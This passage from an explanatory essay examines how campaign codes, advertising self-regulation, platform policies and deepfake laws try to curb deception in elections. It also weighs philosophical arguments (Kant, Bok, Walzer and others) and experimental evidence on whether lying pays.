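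In the United States, the outsiders are often groups that support a candidate without belonging to her campaign. California requires candidates to repudiate them, but a candidate loses nothing if she does so late and quietly, after the attack has worked. Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed to a stronger remedy when they ran against each other for the Senate in Massachusetts in 2012. If an outside group advertised for one of them, that candidate would give half the cost of the ad to a charity of the other's choice. Brown's campaign did have to pay. The pledge covered outside money, not deception, but it shows that rivals can agree to be penalized for what their supporters do. It worked without a court because anyone could see that an ad had run, whereas it is much easier to dispute whether an ad is misleading.

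Candidates can also get around a code by leaving the deception to businesses, which is one reason some reformers look to rules enforced by advertisers, consultants and platforms.

### The pledge as a weapon

A candidate can use a code of conduct to attack her rival by signing first, challenging him to sign, and asking what he is hiding if he hesitates. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that in polls more than 70% of voters said they would be more likely to support candidates who signed a code and kept to it. If that is even roughly true, a candidate who intends to lie also has a strong reason to sign, so voters can learn little from a signature about who is honest.

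Once both have signed, each can accuse the other of a breach, which is easy to do but may take months to settle. Before South Africa's election of May 2014, the opposition Democratic Alliance sent voters a text message saying that an official report showed how President Zuma "stole your money" to build his home. The governing African National Congress took the party to court for spreading false information. The Electoral Court ruled against the Democratic Alliance, but the Constitutional Court reversed that decision in January 2015, eight months after the vote. Several of its judges thought the message was an interpretation of the report, not a statement of fact. So even with proper courts, voters had to choose before they could know whether the message had broken the rules.

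Germany's arrangement avoids some of this because party managers complain to each other privately. But voters don't hear about breaches that the managers settle quietly, so they are no more likely to detect one than they were without the code. A public judge would make voters more likely to detect breaches, but would also give every campaign a new place to make accusations.

Both sides have to trust the judge, and that trust is difficult for a volunteer body to earn. At one Florida committee for fair campaigns, a founder tried to push out the chairman, who left for four months before returning. "These local organizations are really very tough to run effectively," he told Creative Loafing Tampa Bay.

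### Why front-runners and challengers want different rules

In a two-candidate race, any rule that raises one candidate's chances lowers the other's by the same amount. Suppose a front-runner would win 60% of the time if neither side attacked, 55% if attacks were allowed but had to be honest, and 52% if there were no rules. She would like to ban attacks, while her challenger, who has to persuade voters that something is wrong with her, would prefer no rules.

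He might still sign if mutual deception harms him enough. He wins 48% of the time without rules and 45% with an honesty rule, so he should accept the rule if avoiding that harm is worth more to him than three percentage points in his chance of winning. Under a ban on attacks he wins only 40%, so avoiding the harm would have to be worth more than eight points. An agreement limited to honesty should therefore be much easier to reach than one that also demands politeness.

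Most codes forbid both false claims and personal disparagement, and the German agreement of 2024 does so in a single section. It also has a clause against misleading wording that equates democratic center-right parties with far-right ones. That clause protects only some of the signers, mainly the CDU, its Bavarian sister party the CSU, and the FDP. No similar clause protects the SPD, the Greens or the Left from misleading comparisons with extremists on their own side.

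## Self-regulation of political advertising

Under self-regulation, an industry or profession writes and enforces rules for its own members. Rivals who write their own code of conduct need a judge they all trust. Several of the codes for candidates named no judge, but the advertising industry has had one for decades. In New Zealand, the industry's Advertising Standards Authority handled 955 complaints about 306 ads of all kinds in 2025, according to StopPress' *ASA releases Annual Report 2025*. Advertisers changed or withdrew 95 of the 124 ads the authority accepted for review by its complaints board.

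### Why advertisers police themselves

A toothpaste company and its competitors expect to be advertising for decades. If shoppers stop believing toothpaste ads, honest companies lose sales along with dishonest ones, so they all have a reason to fund an industry body that removes misleading ads. This body also spares an honest company the choice between losing customers and copying a rival's lie. If companies ignored it, the government could impose its own rules. The blog post *Factual content in political advertising should be regulated* argues that British advertisers consent to regulation by their own industry's body because of this threat.

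Political parties also expect to advertise for decades, although candidates and the groups that support them may not. But parties have less reason to care whether people believe political ads in general, because the number of seats they compete for stays the same even if voters distrust them all. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority cites research showing that people trust political ads significantly less than commercial ones.

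The threat of legislation is weaker too, because the ministers who would have to make that threat belong to one of the parties. Elections also leave little time for a ruling. If a ruling takes ten weeks, a company that planned to run a misleading toothpaste ad for a year loses the last 42 weeks, or about 80% of the planned run. A party that launches a misleading ad five weeks before an election can still run it until polling day.

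### Britain gives up

Until 1999 the British Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applied part of its code to party posters and newspaper ads, but not the rules about telling the truth. According to Marketing Week's *CAP drops political ads from the regulations* (1999), the theory was that voters could make up their own minds. Before the 1997 election, the ASA banned a Conservative ad that gave the Labour leader, Tony Blair, demonic eyes, because it broke a rule against portraying public figures adversely without their permission, as the ASA's *Most political players shun ad standards that big companies signup to* explains. The ASA could not have stopped the Conservatives from lying about Blair's tax plans in an ad.

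The ASA's *Why we don't regulate political ads* gives several reasons why the industry then exempted election ads altogether. Many rulings would have come after the vote, and ruling for or against a party could have made the ASA look partisan and weakened its authority over ordinary ads. The three main parties also failed to agree to the whole code, including the part about truth.

Several institutions have since suggested that another body should regulate election ads. In 1999 the Neill Committee, which advised on standards in public life, recommended that the parties write a code with the advertising industry. In 2003 the Electoral Commission held a consultation and concluded that the ASA should not regulate election ads. The legal director of the advertising agencies' trade body told Marketing Week that the commission should do it. In 2020 a House of Lords committee called for a code with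 penalties for fundamentally inaccurate ads, but by the following spring the parties had shown no willingness to write one.

The Neill Committee and the Lords committee both relied on the parties to help write the rules that would restrict them. In 2024, when the Conservatives publicized their £2,000 figure for Labour's tax rises, the statistics regulator could criticize the figure, but the ASA could not order the party to stop using it in ads.

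### New Zealand's complaints board

New Zealand's Advertising Standards Authority still rules on election ads. According to the Electoral Commission's *Advice and complaints*, it covers every medium except television and radio, though on social media it considers only posts that someone has paid to promote. Its *Guidance Note on Advocacy Advertising* (2025) requires political advertisers to identify themselves, keep opinion distinguishable from fact and have evidence for factual claims. If someone challenges a factual claim, the advertiser has to prove it. For example, an advertiser who says that the government wasted $85 million on trees needs evidence for the $85 million but not for "wasted".

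The complaints board considers what people are likely to take an ad to mean, so it can deal with ads that mislead through selective use of facts as well as those that make false statements. In July 2026 a woman received a flyer from the National Party, which led the government, saying that Labour's proposed capital gains tax would "hit" rental properties and KiwiSaver, the national retirement savings scheme, among other things. Labour's proposal exempted KiwiSaver, but National argued that many KiwiSaver funds invest in businesses that own buildings, which the tax would cover. A majority of the board found the KiwiSaver claim misleading because most readers would think the funds themselves had to pay the tax. Dexter (2026), in *Complaint partly upheld against 'misleading' National attack ad*, reports that the board told the party in September not to use the ad again in its current form.

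National's campaign chairman, Simeon Brown, replied that the party would "continue to make this point clear". The board had also decided that the flyer's claim about small businesses was not misleading, and Brown said this showed that Labour's own advertising was false. Labour's statement, *National caught misleading Kiwis* (2026), accused National of "a campaign of lies". Each party cited the part of the ruling that favoured it. But Labour's statement would also have told some voters about a misleading claim they had missed, which raises the detection rate.

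The board has upheld earlier complaints against National. In November 2020 RNZ (2020) reported the third upheld that year, over an ad that ran on Facebook for four days and had ended by the time of the ruling. Large cases take much longer. In August 2024 Hobson's Pledge, a campaign group, published an ad about ownership of the foreshore that drew 672 complaints. The Advertising Standards Authority's *Misleading claims in Hobson's Pledge wrap advertisement breached the Advertising Standards Code* (2024) found three of the ad's claims misleading. The Authority released the decision 71 days after the ad appeared, partly because it had given the advertiser and the newspaper extra time to respond.

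The media lawyer Steven Price thinks the authority lets too much through as opinion. In *ASA cops out again* (Price, 2026), he criticizes it for dismissing a complaint, apparently about National's "Triple Your Taxes" ad, because it considered the ad a statement of political opinion. If he is right, a party can avoid having to support a claim with evidence by exaggerating it enough.

The board has no power to fine anyone, so it depends heavily on publishers. Stuff, a large news company, told RNZ (2025) that it checks all political and other advocacy ads against the authority's standards before accepting them. In 2025 it stopped a Hobson's Pledge campaign partway through because of material on the group's website. When a publisher stops an ad, it acts faster than any ruling, and the advertiser loses its audience. But publishers can't block a flyer that a party prints and delivers itself.

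### The American consultants' code

The professionals American campaigns hire to make their ads have their own code. Members of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) sign it every year, promising to refrain from "false or misleading attacks" on an opponent and to document any criticism accurately.

In May 2023 the association announced that the code also prohibits deepfakes. AAPC (2023) defined these as computer-generated images, video or sound based on a person's likeness or voice, realistic enough to mislead voters and intended to do so. Labeling the video as fake is no defense. The association protects satire, but says that satirists let the audience know they are joking. A consultant who follows this rule has in effect promised not to make deepfakes even if the other side's consultants do.

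Enforcement is much weaker. The AAPC can reprimand or expel members, but it describes its discipline as mainly educational and says it is "not an investigative body". It handles complaints confidentially and decides what to make public, so outsiders can't tell how often it punishes anyone. Expelled consultants could also keep working, because campaigns can hire non-members.

Many consultants may not share the association's view of AI. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports on a survey the association conducted in 2026. In it, 20% of Republican consultants, 11% of Democratic ones and 6% of nonpartisan ones thought it would be ethical to make an entire ad with AI without telling the public. With disclosure, the figures were 68%, 56% and 41%. An ad made with AI need not be a deepfake, so these answers don't show that consultants approve of breaking the code.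 But 65% named deepfakes among their top three concerns about AI in campaigns, which suggests that they don't expect the ban to work by itself.

### The Dutch agreement of 2021

Before the Dutch election of March 2021, 11 of the 13 parties in parliament signed a code on political advertising, as did Facebook, Google, Snapchat and TikTok. The interior ministry had asked International IDEA to draft the code as a neutral broker. International IDEA talked with each party separately, wrote a draft based on those talks and proposed compromises.

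Outsiders were less successful elsewhere that year. France's ruling party asked its rivals to endorse a set of pledges it had written, but none did. In Germany, 22 civil society groups offered the parties a detailed code. The parties declined to sign it but issued a one-paragraph joint declaration, and several published unilateral codes. More than three years later, they agreed on common rules for the 2025 election. Parties seem more willing to accept restraint when they have written the terms.

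The Dutch parties that signed the code of conduct promised not to use distorted video or sound, including deepfakes, or deliberately post misleading content. The code was written for a single election, and International IDEA's *Dutch Code of Conduct Transparency Online Political Advertisements* states that compliance is "not enforceable". Geert Wilders's far-right PVV is not among the signers listed in Stapel's *New Code of Conduct on transparency of online political advertising* (2021). In the 2025 campaign, the PVV published more AI-generated images than any other party. DutchReview's *Two right-wing PVV MPs caught creating fake AI images of opposition leader* reports that two of the party's members of parliament ran a Facebook page with fake images of the left-wing leader Frans Timmermans, for which Wilders apologized.

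The party had made no promise to break. But signing a pledge might not have changed much. The far-right Identity and Democracy group signed a European code of conduct in April 2024, yet DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) found that the group's French website had published at least three posters with AI-generated images of migrants.

### Platforms that stop selling political ads

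A platform isn't competing for votes and can refuse an ad before anyone sees it. It can also stop running political ads if they are more trouble than they are worth.

Twitter stopped selling political ads in November 2019. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, argued that politicians should earn their reach, not buy it. The ban cost Twitter very little, since the company said it had earned less than $3 million from ads for the 2018 American midterms, about a tenth of one percent of that year's revenue. Facebook and Google still sold political ads, so campaigns could spend the money there. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and started relaxing the ban the following January. By the end of August 2023, American candidates and parties could advertise again on the platform, by then called X. Musk had said a month earlier that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half. The ban was harder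 to justify now that the company needed money, and Musk had not been the one who promised it.

Meta and Google left a much larger market in the autumn of 2025, when a European Union regulation on political advertising took effect. The regulation requires clear labels, regular reports and a way for the public to complain (UTS, 2026). Both companies argued that it made operating too complicated. Pulse-Z roughly estimates that they gave up about €87 million a year in spending, based on the 2024 European elections. Even several times that amount would be tiny beside the more than $500 billion that the two companies took in that year.

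The Dutch election of 29 October 2025 came weeks later. According to ODIHR (2026), a European election-monitoring office, parties turned to traditional media, where the labels required by the new law took up expensive space. Some people told its observers that reaching young voters with unpaid posts alone had become harder. The HEIO Consortium's *Dutch Parliamentary Elections 2025 Report* (2026) called the election the least transparent in recent Dutch history for political ads. Other platforms kept poor public records of their ads, and parties' voluntary reports described ads vaguely without showing them. Rivals and journalists can't easily expose a misleading ad they never see, so a ban on political ads can make the misleading ads that remain less likely to be caught.

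Many political ads remained in Hungary, which voted in April 2026. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* describes a study of 181 Facebook ads that 14 candidates from the ruling Fidesz party placed that January. Meta removed 19 of them as political. The other 162, almost 90%, avoided explicit party branding. EDMO's *The Houdini Ads* found that the total volume of political ads had fallen, but that politicians were also turning to loyal influencers and more provocative posts. Banning labeled political ads thus gave politicians a reason to disguise them, which is a form of deception.

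It is hard to say who gained from the withdrawal. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* argues that it probably helped the far-right AfD in the Saxony-Anhalt state election, because mainstream German parties had relied more on paid ads. But in the Netherlands, the far-right Forum for Democracy had spent the most on Meta before the ban, about €121,000 of the parties' €399,000. In Hungary, Political Capital's *The Houdini Ads* (2025) found that pro-government advertisers had paid for 87% of political ads on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025. The ban therefore hurt whoever had relied most on paid ads in each country, whether or not those ads were honest.

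### The law behind American campaigns

With no federal rule, about 31 American states regulated political deepfakes by October 2026 and at least 28 required disclosure of AI-generated content, according to Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*. Most of these laws let campaigns run labeled fakes, which the consultants' code does not allow. Many apply only in the 60 or 90 days before an election.

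In Michigan, Aric Nesbitt, a Republican candidate for governor, released an AI-generated ad in which he drove a tractor toward the fallen Democratic governor. The ad ended with a fake version of the state's attorney general saying that Michigan law required her to disclose that AI had made the video. Nesbitt made the required label part of the show, but viewers still learned that the scene was fake. Hermani (2026), in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*, reported in July that AI ads had led to only one campaign finance complaint in the state.

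Texas makes some deepfakes a crime in the 30 days before an election. In September the Democrat Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint against her opponent, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, over ads with a fake image of her in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". His campaign called the ads an obvious parody and later removed them. Goodwin argues that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting, so the period the law covers is also in dispute. In Wisconsin, when lawyers for Rebecca Cooke told her opponent, Derrick Van Orden, to stop posting AI videos in which she said things she had never said, he responded with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist".

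*AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that judges overturned deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws did not exempt satire. A legislature can add an exemption, but then a campaign accused of deception can call its ad a parody, as Patrick's campaign did.

American law prevents broadcasters from vetting candidates' ads as New Zealand's publishers do. The Communications Act of 1934 gives stations no power to censor a candidate's own ads, and since 1959 the Supreme Court has protected stations from libel suits over what those ads say. The consultants' association urged all media to refuse deepfake ads, but federal law forbids television stations from refusing one that comes from a candidate. Stations may turn down ads from outside groups.

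### What made restraint last

| Rule | Who wrote it | Who judges | When a ruling comes | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's advertising code | Advertising industry | Industry complaints board | About ten weeks in one large case | Order not to reuse the ad |
| AAPC's code of ethics | Consultants' association | Its ethics committee | After a confidential process | Reprimand to expulsion |
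| Dutch code of 2021 | Parties, platforms and a neutral broker | Nobody | Never | None |
| Meta's ban in the EU | Meta | Meta | When Meta notices the ad | Removal |
| Texas deepfake law | State legislature | Courts | After a prosecution | Criminal penalty |

*Britain's ASA has had no rule for election ads since 1999.*

Britain and New Zealand both left the regulation of political advertising to an advertising industry body. The British body stopped regulating it when the parties would not agree to a full code. The New Zealand body has continued even though the National Party keeps losing cases, probably because publishers apply the code to everyone and no party can withdraw from it alone. It also helps that the complaints board only has to decide whether an advertiser has evidence for a claim, so it can avoid saying which party is right about taxes.

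A rule that lasts may still not deter anyone. The consultants' code has survived partly because breaking it has such minor consequences, and National kept making its claim about KiwiSaver after the ruling against it. A ruling would change what a party does only if it came within days, while the ad was still winning votes, and if publishers and platforms acted on it. Deciding quickly whether a party has evidence for a claim seems possible, since the party should have that evidence before it makes the claim.

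A party that wants to be honest could publish its evidence with every ad and promise to withdraw any ad that an outside panel rejected, even if its rivals hadn't accepted such a system. That would make its promise easier to check, but its rivals would publicize every ruling against it, as Labour did with the one against National, and would face no rulings themselves.

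## The view that honesty binds even at a loss

A party that keeps a promise to publish its evidence may lose votes if its rivals publish none. People who think honesty is a duty would still hold the party to that promise, because they think voters have a claim not to be deceived, even when someone else is deceiving them.

### Kant and the murderer at the door

The best-known defense of an unconditional duty to be honest is Kant's *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). The French politician Benjamin Constant had attacked an unnamed "German philosopher" for claiming that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is chasing is in our house. Wood (2012), in *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*, explains that a note in the German translation of Constant's pamphlet identified the philosopher as Kant.

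Constant argued that every duty corresponds to somebody's right, so we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it. Nobody has a right to a truth that injures others, so we may lie to the murderer.

Kant agrees that the lie does not wrong the murderer, who had no right to force an answer. But he thinks it wrongs mankind, because the liar does what he can to undermine trust in statements in general, and all contracts depend on that trust. The duty to tell the truth therefore holds "however great the disadvantage that may arise from it". If the truth leads the murderer to the friend, Kant says the householder has harmed the friend by accident but has not wronged him.

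Few people find Kant's argument about contracts convincing. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) calls it "woefully inadequate" and adds that Kant took it from a 1750 pamphlet. One householder's lie plainly leaves contracts intact. Kant could answer that he isn't predicting any effect, but then he would have to explain why such a tiny contribution to distrust wrongs everybody.

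A candidate can justify her promise to campaign honestly without accepting Kant's view that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer looking for his victim. Her audience is voters choosing who will govern them, and they have about as good a right to the truth as anyone. Constant held that no one has a right to a truth that injures others. To use that principle against voters, she would have to say that an honest campaign injures the people who would suffer if she lost, and any candidate could say that.

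Kant's essay also covers less than she has promised. It concerns false declarations, especially where a person can't avoid answering. It doesn't cover an accurate quotation that is cut off too early, like the Vance clip.

Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, offers a modern argument inspired by Kant. People in conflict need to be able to trust what their adversaries say, because otherwise they can't settle the conflict without force. A liar acts on a motive that, if everyone accepted it, would make it irrational to trust speakers at all. The argument doesn't depend on whether anyone discovers a particular lie or on what that lie does to contracts.

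Shiffrin also rejects the idea that truthfulness is a resource we may withhold from people who don't cooperate. She therefore disagrees with anyone who, like Hobbes, would make restraint depend on what the other side does. She argues that a person who has behaved badly can still behave well, and needs honest dealings with others to start doing so again. But like Kant, she is surest about lies. She finds other kinds of deception a harder question, because listeners are sometimes responsible for their own mistaken inferences.

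### Bok on lying to liars and to enemies

The philosopher Sissela Bok accepts that lying is sometimes justified. Her book *Lying* (1978) has separate chapters on lying to liars and lying to enemies, the two excuses a candidate with a dishonest rival is most likely to make. Both rest on the idea that the person deceived has forfeited the right to honesty. A liar, for example, has broken the rule of honesty, so he can't complain when someone lies to him.

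Bok accepts that a liar may have less right to complain about being lied to. But this excuse applies only to lies told to the liar. In a campaign, a candidate who answers a rival's fake with another deceives the voters the rival has already deceived. Those voters have deceived nobody, so they keep their full right to complain.

At most, forfeiture would excuse deceiving the rival himself. Suppose a candidate lets her opponent's staff believe she will spend her last advertising money in one city, then spends it in another. She has misled a competitor about her plans but given no voter a false belief about either candidate. A promise not to deceive the people she is trying to persuade doesn't forbid this.

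*Lying* also provides a general method, which Bole (2018) describes in detail in *Lying in Politics and the Rise of Post-Truth*. Lies start with a negative weight, so anyone tempted to lie must first look for a truthful alternative. If there is none, she should ask whether reasonable people, including those she would deceive, could accept her justification if she gave it openly. Bok suggests that the public could debate in advance what deception to allow in an emergency. Voters might well agree to let a government mislead an enemy about troop movements, but it is hard to imagine them agreeing to let candidates mislead them about opponents.

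Bok applied this to campaigns in a 1990 address in Washington. She said candidates may hear that they will lose unless they use distortions they have always objected to, and that they know how many supporters have a stake in their victory. She advised them to make pacts with their opponents early and to answer attacks forcefully without innuendo, though she didn't claim that this would always win.

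In *Sissela Bok*, a television interview with Bill Moyers, Bok observed that people drop their principles most readily toward enemies and in a crisis. They also identify with a liar who is on their side. All three conditions apply to campaign staff in the last week of a close race, so they are poor judges of whether their own lie is one of the rare justified ones.

### Four arguments for an exception

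In a 1991 article, *When Is "Everyone's Doing It" a Moral Justification?*, the ethicist Ronald Green argued that this excuse is sometimes a good one. Roughly, refusing to join in must bring a party great losses and do nothing to reduce the harm. A candidate whose rivals all deceive may meet the first condition, but she will have trouble meeting the second. If two candidates each mislead 1,000 voters, their advantages cancel, but the voters are still misled, and her refusal would have spared 1,000 of them.

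The excuse works better where the audience has learned to expect a practice and adjust for it. StubHub's full prices, for example, misled buyers who assumed fees would be added.

In *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000), Arthur Applbaum argues that what would be deceit in a private person doesn't become merely good advocacy when a lawyer or a candidate does it. An adversarial system such as a trial works because advocates on each side press their own case. But giving an act a professional name doesn't change what it does to the person on the receiving end, and that person needs a reason to accept the practice. Voters have reason to accept one-sided argument, since they can hear the other side, but much less reason to accept fakes.

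Joseph Heath's *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2006) argues that society lets firms try to ruin each other because competition gives customers better and cheaper goods. A firm may therefore take a rival's customers by cutting prices, however much this hurts the rival. But it should not profit from customers' ignorance, because then it wins without producing the benefit that justifies the competition. The same argument seems to rule out deception in elections if their purpose is to let informed voters choose. The conclusion is less certain if elections are valuable for some other reason.

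Michael Walzer argued in his 1973 essay on "dirty hands" that a good politician must sometimes deceive, even though deception is wrong. Bole quotes him as saying that people who lie for power and glory "set the terms of the competition". In Walzer's view, a politician who refuses to lie cedes the contest to them and fails the people he meant to help. A politician who does lie has still done wrong, and he should feel it and let the public see that he does.

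This challenge is more serious than the others because, on this view, the voters' claim still stands but can be outweighed. Its weakness is that guilt is a poor safeguard. A politician's remorse does nothing for the people he misled, and if remorse is required for office, ambitious candidates will learn to display it.

### Contests without a referee

In *An Adversarial Ethics of Campaigns and Elections*, Bagg and Tranvik (2019) argue that bad behavior is harder to restrain in elections than in sport, law or business. In any contest, conscience, informal penalties or a referee may restrain it. If doping helps cyclists enough, conscience fails because those who refuse to dope stop winning. Informal penalties may fail too. In sport, an official can then disqualify people, and a businesswoman who faces a similar race to the bottom can lobby for regulation.

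Bagg and Tranvik say a candidate has no such last resort, because a regulator who could silence candidates for what they say would endanger the open society that elections protect. She also can't simply quit, as a cyclist can by giving up a medal, because withdrawing may mean abandoning people who badly need her policies.

Only informal penalties remain, and these work poorly when people disagree about what counts as a breach or have to give something up to punish one. A candidate's opponents already vote against her, so only her own supporters can punish her, and doing so means giving up the policies they favor. Bagg and Tranvik think that people across party lines can still recognize and condemn a blatant lie, so lying is "rarely if ever excusable". Pandering, deliberate vagueness and mudslinging are harder to define. If a candidate can't make these tactics unprofitable, she may sometimes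 use them, and may even have a duty to.

They value elections mainly because competition stops any one group from capturing the state. They consider informed consent by voters a fiction, so they don't base their argument on it. Mild deception does little damage to this competition, but treating opponents as illegitimate does a lot. On this point they disagree with philosophers who put honesty first, and the same point determines what Heath's approach would imply for elections.

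Their argument has some gaps. They admit that they can't prove these tactics work, and say it is enough that candidates reasonably believe they do. That lets a candidate deceive people because her consultants think it will work. There are also options between a censor and no referee. New Zealand's complaints board can find a claim misleading without disqualifying anybody, although its rulings often come late. Mraz, in *An Ethics of Campaign Advertising*, gives the businesses that carry political ads a duty to filter them, which would make those businesses a kind of referee.

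They are also closer to supporting an honesty commitment than they may appear. Mudslinging can be accurate, and a vague promise need not create a false belief. They would presumably welcome a candidate's promise never to fabricate footage, but they would object if she also promised never to mislead by choosing which truths to tell and her rival made no such promise.

### One choice at three stakes

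Suppose a candidate's rival publishes a fake recording of her a week before the vote. She can expose the recording as fake, which leaves her with a 46% chance of winning. Her staff also offer her two deceptive replies, either of which would raise that to 50%. One is a fake recording of the rival promising to raise taxes. The other is a real recording in which he says he will raise taxes if the floods return, cut just before the word "if".

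| | Council seat | National election | Rival would end elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | Not the fake | Not the fake | Not the fake |
| Bok | Neither | Neither | Neither, unless nothing honest could work |
| Green | Neither | Neither | Probably neither |
| Applbaum | Neither | Neither | Neither on the ground of her role |
| Heath | Neither | Probably neither | Unclear |
| Walzer | Neither | Possibly either, with guilt | Probably either, with guilt |
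| Bagg and Tranvik | Neither | Possibly the clip | The clip, and almost never the fake |

*What each argument would let the candidate use. None of these authors discusses this case, so the entries extend what they wrote. Kant's essay does not address the clip.*

None of these writers would excuse a candidate who deceives voters to win a council seat. Walzer's dilemma requires a weighty reason to deceive, and Green's excuse requires that she stand to lose a great deal by being honest. Bagg and Tranvik note that many local races never turn into arms races, perhaps because the stakes are lower. Kant and Bok would not need to consider the stakes, because she could reply honestly. Applbaum and Heath would object that she is misleading the people the contest is supposed to serve.

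In a national election, Bagg and Tranvik might excuse the clip, because the two parties would never agree on whether the edit went too far, so nobody could effectively punish it. But the fake is a plain lie, and using it would weaken a norm that people can still enforce. Walzer's argument doesn't distinguish between the two. It depends on how much good the candidate could do in office and whether anything cleaner would work. For Applbaum, higher stakes give voters no more reason to accept being misled, and arguably less. Green's condition still fails because the candidate's refusal would spare some voters a false belief. Kant's answer doesn't change, and neither does Bok's as long as an honest reply is available.

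The hardest case is a rival who would end elections. Kant would still forbid the fake, because the disaster would be a harm that followed from her honesty, not a wrong she had done. Most people will find that hard to accept. *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers* (MacIntyre, 1994) traces an older tradition that permits some untruths for a just reason, though its members agreed that such reasons are extreme or rare. Bok's method also leaves room for exceptions, since voters might agree beforehand that they would rather be tricked once than never vote again. But they would know that every candidate who wanted to trick them would claim there was an emergency.

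Walzer's case for deceiving is strongest here. Heath's reasoning becomes uncertain, since a rule meant to preserve the benefits of competition may lead to the end of competition. Applbaum could allow that preventing a catastrophe might justify the candidate's deceit, but her role as a candidate would not justify it. Green's excuse fits badly, because the candidate would be deceiving to prevent the catastrophe, not because others deceive.

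A candidate considering deception should ask how often candidates in her position are right about their rivals. If one in ten who sincerely believe that their rival would end elections is correct, and deception raises the chance of winning by four percentage points, then one such deception in 250 (0.1 × 0.04) prevents the disaster. That might still be worth it, given how bad the disaster is, but the other 249 electorates would have been deceived without any disaster being prevented.

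She could also truthfully warn voters that her rival intends to end elections. Bagg and Tranvik ask candidates not to call an opponent an existential threat, even if they suspect he is one, except in very extreme cases. Outside those cases, their rules could excuse a misleading clip about taxes but discourage an accurate warning, which a candidate bound only by honesty could give.

### Why principle may be more believable

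Voters would have to believe her warning, and being honest out of duty may help persuade them in a way that being honest out of self-interest can't. If voters know that a party is honest only because lying doesn't benefit it, they should trust it least when the stakes are highest.

Suppose the warning is as likely to be true as false before she speaks. A candidate who is honest on principle gives it only if it is true, while a calculating one gives it either way. If c is the chance that she is the calculating kind, then

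P(true | she gives the warning) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5c) = 1/(1 + c).

If voters think there is a 10% chance that she is calculating, they should be 91% sure the warning is true. If they think the chance is 90%, they should be only 53% sure, so she has told them almost nothing.

Kant says that someone who is asked whether he means to tell the truth, and who first wants to consider possible exceptions, is already potentially a liar. This is a harsh moral judgment but sensible advice to a listener. If voters know that a candidate accepts Walzer's argument, they have to wonder whether her warning about the end of elections is the lie she thinks the emergency requires.

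One reply is that voters can't see motives, so a calculating candidate can give the same speeches about honesty as a principled one, much as liars in the signaling models copy honest candidates. Bok herself thought that after enough public deceptions "even the most honest politicians are suspect", so a principled candidate may get no more credit than the average one.

The occasions that would best distinguish the two are also hard to observe. If the candidate refuses to use the clip, voters won't learn that she had it unless she tells them. But a calculating candidate might also refuse and tell them whenever she expected the credit for refusing to be worth more than the four points.

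## How much deception gains

The four points are an invented figure, and an honest party needs to know the real one. Nobody can randomly assign candidates to lie in a real election the way StubHub assigned visitors to see fees late, so the evidence on g comes from comparisons of politicians, laboratory elections, and experiments with videos and AI chatbots.

### Mayors and a coin toss

Janezic and Gallego (2020) surveyed 816 Spanish mayors and offered a detailed report on the results to those who tossed a coin and reported heads. More mayors reported heads than chance would plausibly produce, so some must have lied. Those who reported heads were about eight percentage points more likely to be re-elected than those who reported tails.

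The coin flip can't show which individual mayors lied. Suppose 70 out of 100 mayors report heads. About 50 really got heads, so 20 of the 50 who got tails lied. Presumably 20 of the 50 who got heads would also have lied if they had got tails. The 70 mayors who reported heads then include 40 who are willing to lie, or 57%, and the 30 who reported tails include none. A gap of eight points between these two groups would mean a gap of about 14 points between mayors willing to lie and the rest (8/0.57).

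That gap would be a very large g if lying had caused it, but some of these mayors did not run again. Among the 627 who did, the gap is six points with a standard error of four, so it could easily be due to chance. Janezic and Gallego also found that members of the two major parties lied more, and those parties may win elections for reasons unrelated to honesty. A mayor who lies to get a survey report also may not lie to voters.

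### Elections in a laboratory

Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider (2020), in *Honesty and Self-Selection into Cheap Talk*, could observe lies directly because they ran the elections themselves. In each round, four participants played politicians, two in each party. Each had 100 points and could spend some to improve their chance of winning the party's nomination. The two nominees then promised three voters a share of 270 points, and the winner could hand over any amount. The groups changed every round, so a politician had little reputation to protect.

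Each extra 10 points a nominee promised raised his chance of winning by about two percentage points. When voters could not see what politicians had spent on the nomination, politicians promised about 233 points on average and planned to hand over about 114. A straight-line extrapolation suggests that a politician who promised only 114 would have lowered his chance of winning by about 26 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the politicians chose their own promises and most promised a lot.

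The voters had reason to believe the promises, since politicians who promised more gave more on average. But roughly a third gave nothing or almost nothing.

Politicians who told bigger lies also spent more on the nomination, probably because they expected to keep more of the money if they won. Fehrler and colleagues estimate that, as a result, voters got about 9% less from likely nominees than they would have from the politicians those nominees beat. When voters could see the spending, they tended to vote against big spenders, and the link between spending and lying was no longer statistically significant, though it was not significantly weaker than when spending was hidden.

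The headline of the University of Bath's press release about the 308-participant experiment, *Candidates who lie more likely to win elections* (2020), overstates the finding. Politicians won nominations by spending and votes by promising, whether or not they meant to keep the promise. One who was willing to hand over 233 points would have done as well as a liar who promised 233. Lying helped only politicians who didn't want to give voters what they were asking for. Similarly, in Kartik and McAfee's model, g is large only for honest candidates whose real views voters won't accept.

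### Real and fake videos

Researchers at Utah Valley University asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a made-up ballot initiative, showed each of them one of four videos, and asked again. Each side of the initiative had one real video and one AI-generated video. According to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026), the researchers found no significant difference in how much the real and fake videos changed people's opinions. Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) reports that among Democrats, Republicans and independents, only 15% to 19% of each group correctly identified the fakes.

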